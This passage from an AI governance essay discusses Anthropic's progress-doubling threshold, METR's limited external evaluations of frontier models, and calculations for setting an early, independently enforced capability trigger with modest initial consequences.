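Anthropic's threshold for a doubling of its pace of progress shows how much can depend on who interprets the evidence. Early in November, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later that week, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but had not seen the confidential evidence. METR's range for the acceleration extended below and above a doubling, so the benchmark data alone fitted either answer. It was up to the company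 to decide whether it had met the threshold.

Outside evaluators do not yet have the authority to make such decisions. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days in September, but did not try to verify that Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its policies. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the public should not rely on that evaluation as formal oversight.

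A binding trigger would probably need a law that gives an independent body access to unreleased models, the right to publish its findings and the power to enforce the consequences. The body would also have to act early. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work, and that testing it and preparing protections takes nine months. If horizons double every four months, they grow about 4.8-fold in that time, so the trigger can be no higher than about 34 hours, or 17 hours if the measured horizon could be half the true one. If horizons double every two months, the limit with the same margin for error is about 3.5 hours, which GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed on even the lowest of METR's three estimates.

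Such an early trigger will produce many false alarms, so its immediate consequences should be modest, such as better security and further tests. A pause could follow at a higher level of capability. The rule should also specify what evidence would end the restrictions. Otherwise, if AI levels off just above the trigger, people could keep missing out on the benefits of a technology that never became dangerous.
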